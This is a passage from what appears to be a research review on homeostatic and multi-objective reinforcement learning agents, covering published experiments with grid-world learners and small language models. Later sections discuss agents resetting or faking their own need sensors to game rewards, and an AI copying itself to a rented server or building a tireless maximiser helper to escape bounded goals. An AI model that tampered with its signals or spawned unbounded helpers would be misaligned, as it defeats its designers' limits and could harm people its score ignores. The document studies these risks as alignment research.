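Adding output to the reward also moves the effective set point for single choices. Keramati and Gutkin show this for very tasty food, which they assume earns a bonus T on top of the reward for reducing drive. With a squared drive, if the food raises the internal level by K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). In their simulation, the agent settled above its real set point. The same algebra applies to work. If a shift lowers the robot's energy by 0.2 and earns 0.4, then with w = 10 the robot judges that shift as if its set point were 0.9. The effect is larger over many shifts, because each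 recharge earns back nearly all the drive-reduction reward lost during the shift, while the output keeps adding up.

### Keeping count of what has accumulated

A practical drawback of taking the logarithm of total output is that the robot has to keep track of its total. A box is worth 0.69 to a robot that has packed none and 0.001 to one that has packed 999. Two robots in the same spot with the same charge should therefore behave differently if one has packed more.

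If the robot's counter resets to zero every morning, its score becomes a sum of daily logarithms, so returns diminish within each day but not from one day to the next. At 1,000 boxes a day, 100 days are then worth 691 instead of 11.5.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a small example of the loss. There are two objectives, and the utility is the lower of their two totals. The first step gives a reward of 4 to one objective, chosen at random. At the second step, the agent picks which objective gets another 4. An agent that remembers the first reward always picks the other objective and scores 4. An agent that sees only its current state picks the wrong objective half the time, which leaves totals of 8 and 0 and a score of 0, so it averages 2.

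As with a threshold on a total, the remedy is to add the rewards so far to the agent's state, which researchers then call an augmented state. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state still needs to receive rewards after deployment to keep this total up to date, which earlier work had overlooked. An ordinary agent doesn't need rewards once it has finished learning, because its policy is fixed and depends only on its surroundings. Needing rewards after deployment is no trouble in a video game, but it can be for a robot, since laboratories often measure reward with equipment such as thermal cameras and motion-capture systems that the robot won't have once deployed. The same problem arises after training in simulation when the reward depends on variables that only the simulator can read.

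They suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions to keep the running total. This works poorly if the designer adds the model only at deployment. In their example, the model would predict the average first reward, 2 to each objective, so the agent would again have to guess and would average 2. If a safer route always gives 3 to each objective, the agent should take it, but it will learn to do so only if it trains with the predicted rewards from the start.

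Vamplew and Foale mention that agents need no extra memory when their environment has no randomness or their task gives rewards only at the end. A battery-powered robot doesn't need it for its energy needs either, because the battery's charge already reflects all the energy gained and spent. If the robot can read its charge, it can compute its drive at every step without remembering its history. Needs of this kind are easier to protect after deployment than a cap or a logarithm on lifetime output. An agent can't read a need that builds up invisibly, like the toxic dose, unless someone adds a way to measure it.

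### Planning with a running total

Dynamic programming is a family of methods that find the best policy by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend it to utilities of a total by adding a running total, which they call the stock, to the state. After each step the stock changes by the rule

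new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the same units as future rewards. With γ = 0.9, an agent with a stock of −3 that earns a reward of 1 moves to −2/0.9, or about −2.22. It then needs about 2.22 units of reward at the next step to reach zero, because discounting has made each unit worth less.

The method then goes as follows:

1. For each combination of state, stock and action, the agent works out the whole range of future totals and their probabilities.
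2. It adds the stock to each possible total, applies the utility function and averages the results.
3. It chooses the action with the highest average, and uses that choice to recalculate the range of totals for the states that lead there.
4. It repeats this until it has looked far enough ahead.

An average of the future totals would not be enough. If the agent wants exactly 3 and an action gives either 0 or 6 with equal probability, the average is 3, but the agent misses its target by 3 every time.

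The starting stock works as a set point. Suppose an agent collects apples worth 1 each, without discounting, and its utility is minus the distance of the stock from zero. An agent that starts at −3 collects three apples and stops, and one that starts at −2 collects two. Vamplew and colleagues propose the same utility for agents that should stop once they have enough. They note that diminishing returns would not make a single-objective agent stop, because it would still gain from every further unit. Ávila Pires and colleagues also apply the method to homeostasis, with one stock for each need. With discounting, however, the stock drifts. At γ = 0.99, an unmet deficit grows to 2.7 times its size in 100 steps, even if the body has not changed.

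The method can handle any utility of the total if the task has a fixed maximum length and no discounting. With discounting, the utility function must rank outcomes the same way after they are all multiplied by the discount factor γ. The distance from a target meets this condition, but the logarithm ln(1 + x) does not. In endless tasks, the proof also requires the slope of the utility function to have a limit, which rules out a squared loss. A designer who wants a logarithm of total output would therefore do better to plan in fixed periods, such as a month of work, than to run the robot indefinitely with discounting.

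Ávila Pires and colleagues also cite a proof that, without a stock, dynamic programming in such fixed-length tasks can optimise only linear and exponential utilities. Exponential utility works because exp(−(past + future)) equals exp(−past) × exp(−future), so the past multiplies the value of every option by the same number. But MORE sums exponentials over several objectives, each with its own past, so an agent using it to balance lifetime totals still needs to track the running total for each objective.

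Their learning agent, which uses a neural network instead of exact calculation, came fairly close to the reward totals it was asked for. In a small grid with rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, a single trained agent received eight target totals between −8 and 7, and its average total was within 0.15 of each. In the Atari game Pong, one agent could produce various scores on request.

A harder test combined a required total reward with an open-ended objective to finish quickly. The agent lost 1 point for every step and 50 for each unit by which it fell short of the required reward, which it could earn by waiting in a corner. When it had to collect at least 3, it collected 3.62 on average and took 10.8 steps, though 10 would have been enough. When it had to collect at least 1, it took 11.6 steps, though 8 would have been enough, and still fell short by 0.2 on average. In a separate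 test of caution, some runs earned nothing. In those runs, the agent misjudged its prospects and began to act at random, and its stock became so negative that no future reward could make up for it.

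## Do trained agents keep their needs met while pursuing more?

In most published tests, trained agents don't keep their needs met, but pursuing extra output is rarely the reason. Learning agents in small grid worlds left their food and drink badly out of range whether or not there was gold to collect. Two language models kept a single need close to its target, but when they had two needs, they often drove one far past its target, even though every extra unit lowered their score.

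### A bad objective or a bad learner

An agent can neglect a need because neglect raises its score, or because it hasn't learned which actions score highest. With w = 10 and linear output, a packing robot raises its score by emptying its battery to pack 11 extra boxes, but emptying it for only 8 is a mistake because it lowers the score.

In both cases, an observer would see a dead battery beside a pile of boxes. More training should fix a robot that drains its battery for 8 boxes. If the offer is 11 boxes, more training will make the robot drain its battery more reliably, so the designer has to change the objective instead.

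A trained agent may neglect its needs because it learned poorly or because of its objective. To tell which, we can work out what an agent that kept its needs met would have scored in the same world under the same rules. If it would have scored more than the trained agent, the neglect was a failure of learning. In Al-Husaini and Rolf's curiosity experiments, a different rule for combining the rewards removed most of the neglect, which suggests the objective was at fault. The objective is also at fault if an agent can score well by resetting its own needs, as Metoyer's agents can.

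### Food, drink and gold

Pihlakas's grid worlds make the comparison possible because he also wrote fixed rules for a careful agent to follow. Each map is 7 by 7 squares, including a wall around the edge that leaves 5 by 5 to move in. The agent observes its surroundings and its own food and drink levels. It loses points for too little or too much of either and gains points for eating and drinking. In one version, it also gains points for gold, without limit.

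Pihlakas tested three standard learning methods, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three kinds of neural network. DQN is Q-learning with a network in place of the table, while PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly. Each agent trained for about a million steps and then played 100 test episodes of 400 steps. He repeated the whole procedure 100 times. In the main version, the map layout changed from episode to episode so that an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

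He also tested GPT-4o mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024. It read a description of the map at each step and replied with a one-word move. It practiced for only one episode, in which it saw its rewards, and then played one test episode without seeing them.

The table gives average scores on the changing maps. The scores for DQN, PPO and A2C are from the simplest of the three networks, with which DQN got the best score with gold of any trained learner (−174.82).

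| Agent | Food without limit | One need | Two needs | Two needs and gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 | −177.25 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 | −174.82 |
| PPO | 6.14 | −92.28 | −184.48 | −182.92 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 | −184.54 | −183.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 | −169.05 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 | 16.73 |

The learners did just as badly with no gold on the map, so gold outweighing food and drink can't have caused the failure in the last column. With two needs and nothing else to pursue, every learner scored slightly worse than random moves. Even with a single need, none beat random moves by more than 0.1.

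The objective didn't favour neglect either. With gold on the map, the hand-written rules scored more than 190 points above the best trained learner, so a careful agent would have done far better under the same scoring. (In another of Pihlakas's worlds, where food regrows slowly, the same rules scored lower than random moves, so they aren't always close to the best possible. Here it is enough that they show a much higher score was available.)

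DQN and GPT-4o mini matched the hand-written rules when more food was always better, but they struggled when food had to stay within a range.

GPT-4o mini probably never ate or drank in the tests without gold. Its score with two needs is exactly double its score with one, and some A2C learners got exactly the same two scores on maps that never changed. Scores that don't vary with the map or the learner probably come from agents that never ate or drank. If GPT-4o mini also went without food and drink when there was gold, then gold accounts for the 16-point difference between its last two scores. Gold would then seem to have outweighed its needs, even though it had neglected them just as much without gold.

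The totals with gold also overstate how well every agent met its needs. Random moves scored 4.5 points more when there was gold to find by chance, and that gain doesn't measure eating or drinking. So GPT-4o mini's lead over random moves in the last column is poor evidence that it met its needs better.

Keeping the same map throughout training and testing helped only a little. DQN's score rose to −164.60 with gold and to −72.91 with one need, still far below the 8.20 of the hand-written rules. A million steps with off-the-shelf methods is a modest amount of training, and a longer run or a better method might well succeed. GPT-4o mini's result is even weaker evidence because it comes from one run per world. In the worlds with gold, its message history also exceeded its context window, so the software dropped the oldest messages, which held its practice.

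Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN did notably well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent. That failure rate might be acceptable in a game, but in a heating system it could leave one hospital in twenty cold.

### Two needs and no map

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map, because navigating one is a task in itself. It tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, in ten runs of 100 steps for each task. At each step, the model reads the level of its need, replies with the number of units it wants to consume, and then sees its reward as text. The level also moves by a few units at random. Consuming can only raise the level, so a model that overshoots has to wait for random changes to bring the level back down.

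The reward gives 1 point for each unit consumed and subtracts about 10 points for each unit by which the level misses its target, with no penalty in a small range around the target. This is the kinked loss described earlier. When the level is already too high, consuming one more unit adds 1 point and subtracts about 10 in the same step, so even an agent that ignored the future would stop. Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the task so that the best-scoring action is also the one they want.

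With one need, both models mostly succeeded. In the grid world, GPT-4o mini had done no better with one need than moving at random, so at least part of that failure came from the grid world's set-up rather than from difficulty with the idea of a target.

With two needs, both models often drove one of them far past its target. The needs were independent and the model gave a separate number for each, so this was the first task done twice. In the worst published run, GPT-4o mini's second need was already about 300 units too high by step 30, and then its consumption began to accelerate.

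| Step | Consumed for second need | First need, distance from target | Second need, distance from target | Penalty for second need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 15 | 6 | 309 | about 3,090 |
| 35 | 35 | 6 | 418 | about 4,180 |
| 47 | 85 | 2 | 1,038 | about 10,380 |
| 99 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 | about 109,840 |

At step 99 the model earned 325 points for consuming and lost about 109,840 for being far from the target. The last 325 units alone lost it ten times as many points as they earned. By then it could not recover, because random changes of at most 7 units a step would have taken more than 1,500 steps to bring the level down.

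The first need stayed close to its target throughout. At step 100 it was 6 units too low, and the model consumed exactly 6 units for it. So the model could still regulate one need while it was driving the other out of control.

The experiment did not train the models on these rewards, so this is a learner's failure in a loose sense. The two language models had only the written instructions and the numbers they got back. The result shows how well they kept to a stated goal over 100 steps. An agent trained on this reward for a million steps could behave quite differently.

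How often the models failed is unclear because Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish no failure rates, though the runs they print include at least three of GPT-4o mini's ten runs with two needs. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some runs succeeded to the end, but that a model usually didn't recover after going wrong. They argue for examining runs individually because failures start at different steps and affect either need, so averaging would obscure them.

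That is a good argument against plotting the average level, but counting the runs that ended more than, say, 50 units off target would avoid the problem. Anyone could do this, because the raw logs are public.

### Counting up and counting down

The same two models also had to balance two open-ended goals. They could harvest up to 10 units a step and split them freely between the goals. Each goal gave less reward per unit as its total grew, so the best plan was to keep the two totals roughly equal.

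In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from an even split to giving the first goal 10 units and the second none at every step from step 11 until the end. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. If returns were logarithmic, another unit of the neglected goal would at that point have been worth about seven times as much as another unit of the favoured one. Adding a sentence recommending balance to the instructions improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still ended one such run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

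Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four hypotheses for these failures, and treat their results as evidence about behaviour that doesn't settle the mechanism.

The first possible explanation is that a language model, which is built to predict the next piece of text, starts continuing the pattern of its recent answers and stops following its instructions. The printed runs fit this well. In the accelerating run, most of the model's requests for the second need were 5 larger than the one before (15, 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 325). In the run that ended at 125 and 1,105, GPT-4o mini's splits went 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, then stayed at 0–10 because the limit prevented the pattern from going further.

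In a third run, when its second need was already more than 200 units too high, GPT-4o mini asked for 10 units, then 9, then 8, and so on down to 3. An agent trying to consume as much as possible would have no reason to shrink its requests, and one trying to reach the target would have asked for nothing.

The second hypothesis is that the models fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, because more reward normally counts as better in learning from reward. This fits the accelerating run but not the countdown. It also does not easily explain why the model kept the first need near its target in the accelerating run, when it had the same opportunity to maximise that need.

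Third, the models' developers may have trained them on plain sums of several objectives, which often let a model score well by pursuing one objective and ignoring the rest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point to a 2022 Anthropic paper that combined helpfulness and harmlessness with linear weights, and they suggest training on concave scores instead. That would be worth trying for other reasons. But a plain sum of two equally weighted goals gives a 10–0 split the same score as a 5–5 split, so it would explain a model's indifference to balance better than its drift to one extreme.

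The last hypothesis is that long, repetitive tasks shift a model's internal state towards more extreme behaviour, somewhat as boredom or tiredness affects people. Pihlakas and Kuriakose warn against taking the comparison literally. They recorded only what the models wrote, so they can't distinguish this explanation from the others.

In its revised abstract, *BioBlue* puts forward only the hypothesis about patterns in the model's own answers. The paper also notes that this hypothesis does not explain why the runaway behaviour appeared only with several objectives. A single need gives the model just as many of its own answers to copy. Perhaps answering with two numbers lets one fall into a pattern while the other still responds to events, as in the accelerating run, but nobody has tested this.

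### Newer models and larger worlds

Both models in these tests are small and date from 2024. Language models have since become far better at long tasks, so today's best models might keep two needs steady for 100 steps. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tests on models from 2025 or 2026.

The more general weakness has lasted longer. *DeLoop* (2026) describes language-model agents that repeat actions to no purpose even when they work from summaries meant to record what they have already tried. Its remedy is to find places where an agent later broke out of a loop by itself, and to train the agent to take that better action sooner. This sort of training might help if the first hypothesis is right, though the paper's agents have no needs or set points.

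Long tasks are also difficult for other reasons. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes performance falling sharply as tasks require more steps. In one example, a robot agent can reliably move one coloured cube but fails completely when the task takes three steps.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) traces many such failures to agents choosing whatever looks best at the next step, even when the state of the world and the scoring are explicit. Making agents look ahead and use the value of later outcomes to choose their current action reduced these failures, and often let smaller models outperform larger ones.

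Short-sightedness can't explain the runaway need, because in that case the best next step was also the best step in the long run. It could easily matter for the packing robot, which might value its battery correctly and still work until it was too far from the charger to reach it.

Some much larger simulations now combine needs with open-ended work. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), language-model agents work, produce goods and trade while maintaining their energy, health and satiety (how well fed they are). All work uses energy and satiety, sleep restores energy, and too little sleep damages health. This seems like a good test of whether agents neglect their needs to earn money.

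But the platform rejects any action that would push one of these levels below zero, and the agent loses no time or resources when that happens. This safety filter keeps the levels from going negative however hard the agents pursue money, so the levels can't show whether the agents would have held back on their own.

The simulation also makes worn-out agents less productive, which gives them a reason to rest so they can earn more later. That reason is only as strong as the loss of future output, as with the robot that protects its battery to pack more boxes tomorrow. Each level has an upper limit that depends on the agent's housing, so the levels are stores to keep filled, without the penalty for excess that a set point brings.

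### One learner or one for each need

If agents with several needs fail partly because learning is hard, a better way of learning might help. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single learner for four needs with four separate learners, one for each need. The agent lived in a grid with a different resource concentrated in each of four places. Its level of each resource started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. The agent learned over a single life of 30,000 steps, without resets.

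The single learner was one large network rewarded for reducing the agent's overall drive. The four smaller networks had about as many parameters in total, and each was rewarded only for reducing its own drive. The agent added the four networks' estimates for each possible action and took the action with the highest total.

The single learner could reach its set points, but it did better the longer it acted largely at random at the start, up to 10,000 steps, the longest period Dulberg and colleagues tried. The separate learners matched or beat the best single learner with almost no random phase, and they settled near the set points sooner. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the learners explore for one another. When the water learner's choice prevails and the agent walks to water, the food learner gets data from a part of the grid it would never have chosen to visit.

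Halfway through, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20. This disturbed the single learner's other three levels, which didn't clearly recover, while the separate learners kept theirs steady. The researchers present this as a benefit of separate networks, each of which may be less sensitive to changes that don't concern its own need.

Part of the difference may come from the objective instead. The single learner's drive is the square root of the sum of the four deviations, each raised to the fourth power. With one level stuck 15 units above its set point, the drive is 225. If another level then falls 1 unit below its set point, the drive rises only to about 225.002, so restoring that level earns a reward of about 0.002, while a separate learner earns 1 for the same recovery.

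If the stuck level stayed in the formula, as the definition implies, the single learner had almost no reason to look after the other three levels. Keramati and Gutkin used the same effect to explain why hunger suppresses other motives, but here the cause would be an excess that the agent couldn't correct. A fairer test would give both agents the same sum of separate drives.

All four objectives in the experiment have set points, so it can't show whether separate learners would protect a need from an open-ended goal. If a designer added a fifth learner for boxes, its estimates would go into the same sum as the others, and a large enough gain in boxes would outweigh the needs, as it does in a weighted sum.

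Separate learners might make this worse. Each one estimates future rewards as if it will choose every action from the next step on. The energy learner would therefore rate one more shift as nearly harmless, because its estimate assumes the agent will recharge straight afterwards, no matter how many times the box learner has determined the action instead. Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the plain sum with another learner that adjusts the weight of each drive as circumstances change, but they didn't build one.

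Agents that keep learning over a long period would be the natural subjects for a test with both kinds of goal. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews such agents and finds methods for weighing objectives, handling risk, and trading present against future reward. None of the experiments it covers follows one agent through a single continuing life as it maintains all of these trade-offs and revises them when its priorities change.

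## What happens when the agent can reset its own needs or delegate its work?

An agent that can reset its own needs may never learn its task, even when its reward favours doing the task. Metoyer gave learning agents a free action that set all their needs to zero, and nearly all of them failed tasks that most agents without the action learned. The bounded needs crowded out the work, which is the opposite of the usual fear. Delegation raises a different problem, because an agent that can build a helper no longer has to choose between its needs and its output. It can meet its own needs while the helper works without limit.

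### Three needs and a reset

Metoyer's agents worked in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, and finishing faster earns more.

The agent also has three needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, rises a little at every step and has a set point of 0. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door lowers its need by up to 1. The drive is the sum of the three squares, and the agent earns drive-reduction reward on top of its reward for the task. (Since 0 is also the lowest possible level, the agent can't overfill these needs as it could a battery.)

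In some runs, an action that otherwise did nothing reset all three needs to 0. Using it at the start of an episode immediately earned a reward of 0.75. Metoyer used PPO to train 20 agents in each setting for two million steps, and counted an agent as solving the task if it succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training. The settings differed in how fast the needs grew and in whether the learner rescaled its estimates of how much better each action was than its usual behaviour.

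| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey overall, 2 of 80 agents with the reset solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Agents with only the task reward and no needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with rescaling. So in that setting the slower-growing needs helped the agents learn, but needs that the agents could reset were worse than having no needs.

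### Why this was a failure of learning

The agents would have scored far higher by solving the task. Since drive-reduction reward can't add up to more than the starting drive, an agent that never solves the task can't score above 0.75, no matter how often it resets its needs.

Metoyer found the shortest solution on 200 layouts of each task and calculated the score for following it with one reset at the first step, or with a second reset just before the goal. The better of these two plans scored at least 1.46 on every layout, about twice the maximum score from needs alone. The trained DoorKey agents scored about 0.7 on the same layouts. They did get reward for resetting their needs, but they would have got far more by resetting once or twice and then solving the task.

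An ideal agent gains very little from the reset. On a smaller grid, where Metoyer could compute the exact best policy, access to the reset raised the best score by only 0.012 when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster. The best policy used the reset once in the first case and twice in the second, and reached the goal in both cases.

The trained agents' actions were close to random, and they did not reset their needs compulsively. They used the reset on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting, compared with the 14 per cent expected from choosing evenly among the seven actions. When needs grew slowly, they used it less often than chance. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and their episodes usually ran almost to the time limit.

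Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. An agent acting at random resets its needs about once every seven steps. At the slower growth rate, each need rises by only about 0.04 in that time, for a drive of about 0.006. Random behaviour therefore already earns most of the 0.75, and the agent can learn little from its needs except when to press. The reward for solving the task is rare, so the frequent small rewards for relief may obscure it when the learner rescales its estimates. The effect of rescaling is hard to check, because without it the agents failed even when they had only the task reward.

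The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but didn't end up solving the task reliably, only 7 ever achieved a success rate of 10 per cent and then lost at least half of it. So most of these agents never learned the task, rather than learning it and then giving it up for the reset.

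### A price on each reset

Charging the agent for each reset restored the task. The table gives Metoyer's results for DoorKey with slow-growing needs and rescaling.

| Price per reset | Solved | Share of steps spent resetting | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

On the smaller grid, the exact best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for each use exceeds 0.0114, and the trained agents changed their behaviour somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. A rough calculation may explain this range. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that resets on one step in seven incurs a discounted total of about 14 times the penalty. At 0.01 that is 0.14, so random behaviour is still worthwhile. At 0.1 it is 1.4, which is more than the agent could ever gain from meeting its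 needs, so it has a strong reason to stop acting at random.

Even with a penalty of 0.1 for resetting, agents learned more slowly than those that had no reset. Their success rate over the whole of training averaged 60 per cent, compared with 90 per cent. Seven of the 20 penalised agents still used the reset at least once per episode on average, but they also solved the task.

A penalty for resetting is harder to set when output has no limit. Suppose the packing robot can set its battery gauge to 1 without charging. A trip to the charger takes ten steps, changing the gauge takes one, and the robot packs one box per step. Each reset lets it pack nine more boxes, so the penalty has to exceed the reward for nine boxes. Like any fixed weight, a penalty that is high enough today may be too low once the robot works faster. The designer also has to detect every reset to penalize it, and a designer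 who can do that may be able to block resets altogether.

Changing the rule that combines the needs with output doesn't help, because every such rule relies on the gauge reading. A soft-minimum gives no extra weight to a need that appears to be met, and a multiplier doesn't rise when no limit appears to be broken. Strict priority could make matters worse. If the gauge reads 0.7 and the threshold is 0.8, the robot will put off any number of boxes to raise the reading, and the quickest way is to change the gauge.

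The battery itself still offers some protection, because a robot can't pack with a flat battery. A robot that has to keep a hospital ward warm has no similar check if it holds the thermometer next to a lamp. A designer can reduce the risk by placing the sensor out of the robot's reach, or by using several sensors that are hard to fool at the same time.

Other people can interfere with the signal too. In *faul sname s shortform*, a debate about homeostatic agents on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that such agents are easy to exploit by manipulating the things they maintain or the signals they use. For instance, a thief could make the gauge read 0.3 and take the boxes while the robot recharges. The user who started the debate, faul sname, replies that a maximiser has the same weakness wherever its picture of the world is wrong. That seems right, but an attacker who knows the set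 point of a need also knows what will draw the agent away.

### What the failed predictions show

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 failed. One failed hypothesis was that agents would keep using the reset at a penalty of 0.1 and only 3 of 20 would solve the task. All 20 solved it. Metoyer also expected about 6 of 20 agents to solve KeyCorridor when the reset had no penalty, but none did.

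Several of the other failures involve a second way to exploit needs, which Metoyer calls farming. Agents without a reset could relieve the same need over and over by dropping the key and picking it up again. In DoorKey with rescaling, none of 20 agents did this persistently when needs grew by 1/160 a step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

Farming brought no net gain, and the agents lost between 1.3 and 1.5 points on their needs over an episode. In replays, agents trained with needs growing by 1/20 a step kept the need to pick things up fairly low, at 0.10 to 0.33, while the other two needs rose to 0.9 or higher. They looked after one need at the expense of the others, much as the language models in *BioBlue* did.

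A formula using the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the need reward did not predict farming correctly. Metoyer also expected farming to stop if agents started some early episodes in the same room as the goal, because they would find the goal before farming became a habit. But 10 of 20 agents farmed with this change, compared with 9 of 20 before it. Farming never lasted in KeyCorridor, despite a prediction that it would.

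The results didn't support the predictions about the benefits of needs either. Metoyer expected needs that keep refilling to make agents hurry, but those agents took a median of about 312,000 steps to first solve DoorKey, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never refilled. The benefit probably came from the one-off rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which a designer had chosen because those steps lead to the goal. When agents had only the need to see new views, 11 of 20 solved the task at the slowest growth rate and none at a faster one. With a simple bonus for views the agent hadn't seen often in that episode, 17 of 20 solved it.

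These results come from two small tasks and one learning method with mostly fixed settings. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that rewards the learner for keeping its behaviour random, which could matter a great deal because the failing agents ended up nearly random. The scores for the best plans assume an agent that can see the whole map, but the trained agents saw only a 7 by 7 window. Metoyer timestamped the predictions without using an outside service, so readers can't confirm the times.

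The task reward was finite too, so the experiments show that a bounded need can crowd out a bounded task, but not what happens when output has no limit. A much larger reward for output might make the goal stand out enough for the agents to learn it. But that would raise a different worry, because an agent that learned well would quickly reset its needs and spend all its remaining time on output.

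### A helper that never stops

In a January 2025 LessWrong post, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas argues that bounded goals limit the damage an agent can do, because an agent whose needs are all met is content to rest. A reader objected in the comments that agents with modest goals tend to turn themselves into strong maximisers, or to build them.

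The commenter imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin to make the paperclips a little safer, because that is too much work. But it can rent a server and copy its own program there with the laziness removed. The copy works tirelessly to raise the chance of 100 paperclips from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent, which gives the original a small benefit for almost no effort.

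The commenter says that giving the AI other goals doesn't change this. An agent with several needs would normally stop guarding the paperclips to eat lunch, but if it has a helper, it can eat lunch while the helper builds the fortress.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same objection using the example of a lazy person who sees a chance to create a much harder-working servant. Someone who stops when a job is done might also create the servant, if that is about as easy as doing the job. Yudkowsky and Soares add that combining a satisfied preference with an unsatisfied one leaves the total unsatisfied. The packing robot has both kinds of goal, so even with a full battery it always has a reason to want more boxes, and therefore a helper.

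### Is the helper worth its cost?

In his reply in *All of Roland Pihlakas's Comments + Replies*, Pihlakas agreed that an agent might build a maximiser in this way, and added that people might too, out of laziness and a preference for simpler mathematics. He considers homeostasis only one of several properties a safe agent needs. But he disputed the idea that a helper requires nothing from the agent.

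For an agent that has only needs, the decision to build a helper depends heavily on the resources required. Suppose the packing robot is at its set point, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that something will empty its battery overnight. With w = 10, that risk gives an expected loss of 0.001, so a helper that guards the charger perfectly can prevent at most that much loss. If building the helper takes 0.02 of the robot's energy, the robot incurs a loss of 0.004, so it shouldn't build one.

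Adding an open-ended goal changes the result. Earlier, a robot using SFELLA and working alone packed 18 boxes and stopped at n = 0.82, for a score of about 2.6. If it can instead use 0.02 of its energy to build a helper that packs a million boxes, its score is about 13.8. It would build the helper even if that took half of its charge. A robot that ranks energy above output would also build the helper, as long as its energy stayed above the threshold.

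Schemes that protect the robot's battery do little to limit the total amount of work when the robot can delegate to a helper with its own power supply. These schemes make the robot weigh boxes against its own energy, and the helper's work doesn't use that energy. The robot's needs stay met, as its designer asked, but the extra work can harm whatever the robot's score leaves out, such as the building's power supply or the other people who need it.

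### What the agent would want its helper to want

Pihlakas also replied that a properly built helper should take account of the main agent's needs, and that the main agent might consider the side effects before starting it. The agent has a reason to pass its needs on, because it generally does best with a helper that shares its whole score. If the score includes the temperature of a ward, for example, a helper that ignores the temperature could lower the score by more than its work raises it.

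The agent has no such reason to pass on laziness. In the paperclip example, the AI dislikes its own effort but doesn't mind the helper's. Similarly, the packing robot wants its helper to leave the robot's battery alone, but doesn't mind if the helper drains a dozen others. A designer who wants a restraint to survive delegation therefore has to base it on the state of the world rather than on how much work the agent itself does.

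The third part of the reply is diminishing returns. Pihlakas applies them to the instrumental goal of building the fortress, so the helper should at some point stop building walls and turn to something else. The robot has some reason to give its helper diminishing returns too. If the robot values boxes logarithmically, a helper that valued them linearly would take long-shot gambles that the robot would refuse. Diminishing returns can move the helper's work from one goal to another, but a logarithm has no maximum, so a helper that has nothing else to do, and whose effort no one counts, will keep packing for any gain above zero.

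Pihlakas also points out that the paperclips don't have to stay in the bin forever, since whoever ordered them will probably take them away. This removes the reason for the fortress in that example, but it wouldn't help with a continuing need, such as a warm room, where the helper can always find another way to make failure slightly less likely.

### Aiming for safe enough

A threshold on risk would prevent the endless improvement. In the LessWrong debate, one participant asked whether homeostatic agents would try to lower the chance of losing their balance in the future. If so, the participant argued, they are maximisers "under a paper-thin disguise", and if not, they are unlikely to be powerful. faul sname replied that such agents would be driven to reduce the risk when it is above a threshold, not to reduce it as far as possible.

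For example, if the packing robot counts any risk of an empty battery below 1 per cent as good enough, it gains nothing from a helper that lowers the risk from 0.01 per cent to 0.0001 per cent. The threshold gives the robot no reason to leave the helper unbuilt, though, and the output goal may be a reason to build it. The robot could be indifferent to a helper that packs another million boxes only if its output goal had a similar threshold or a cap.

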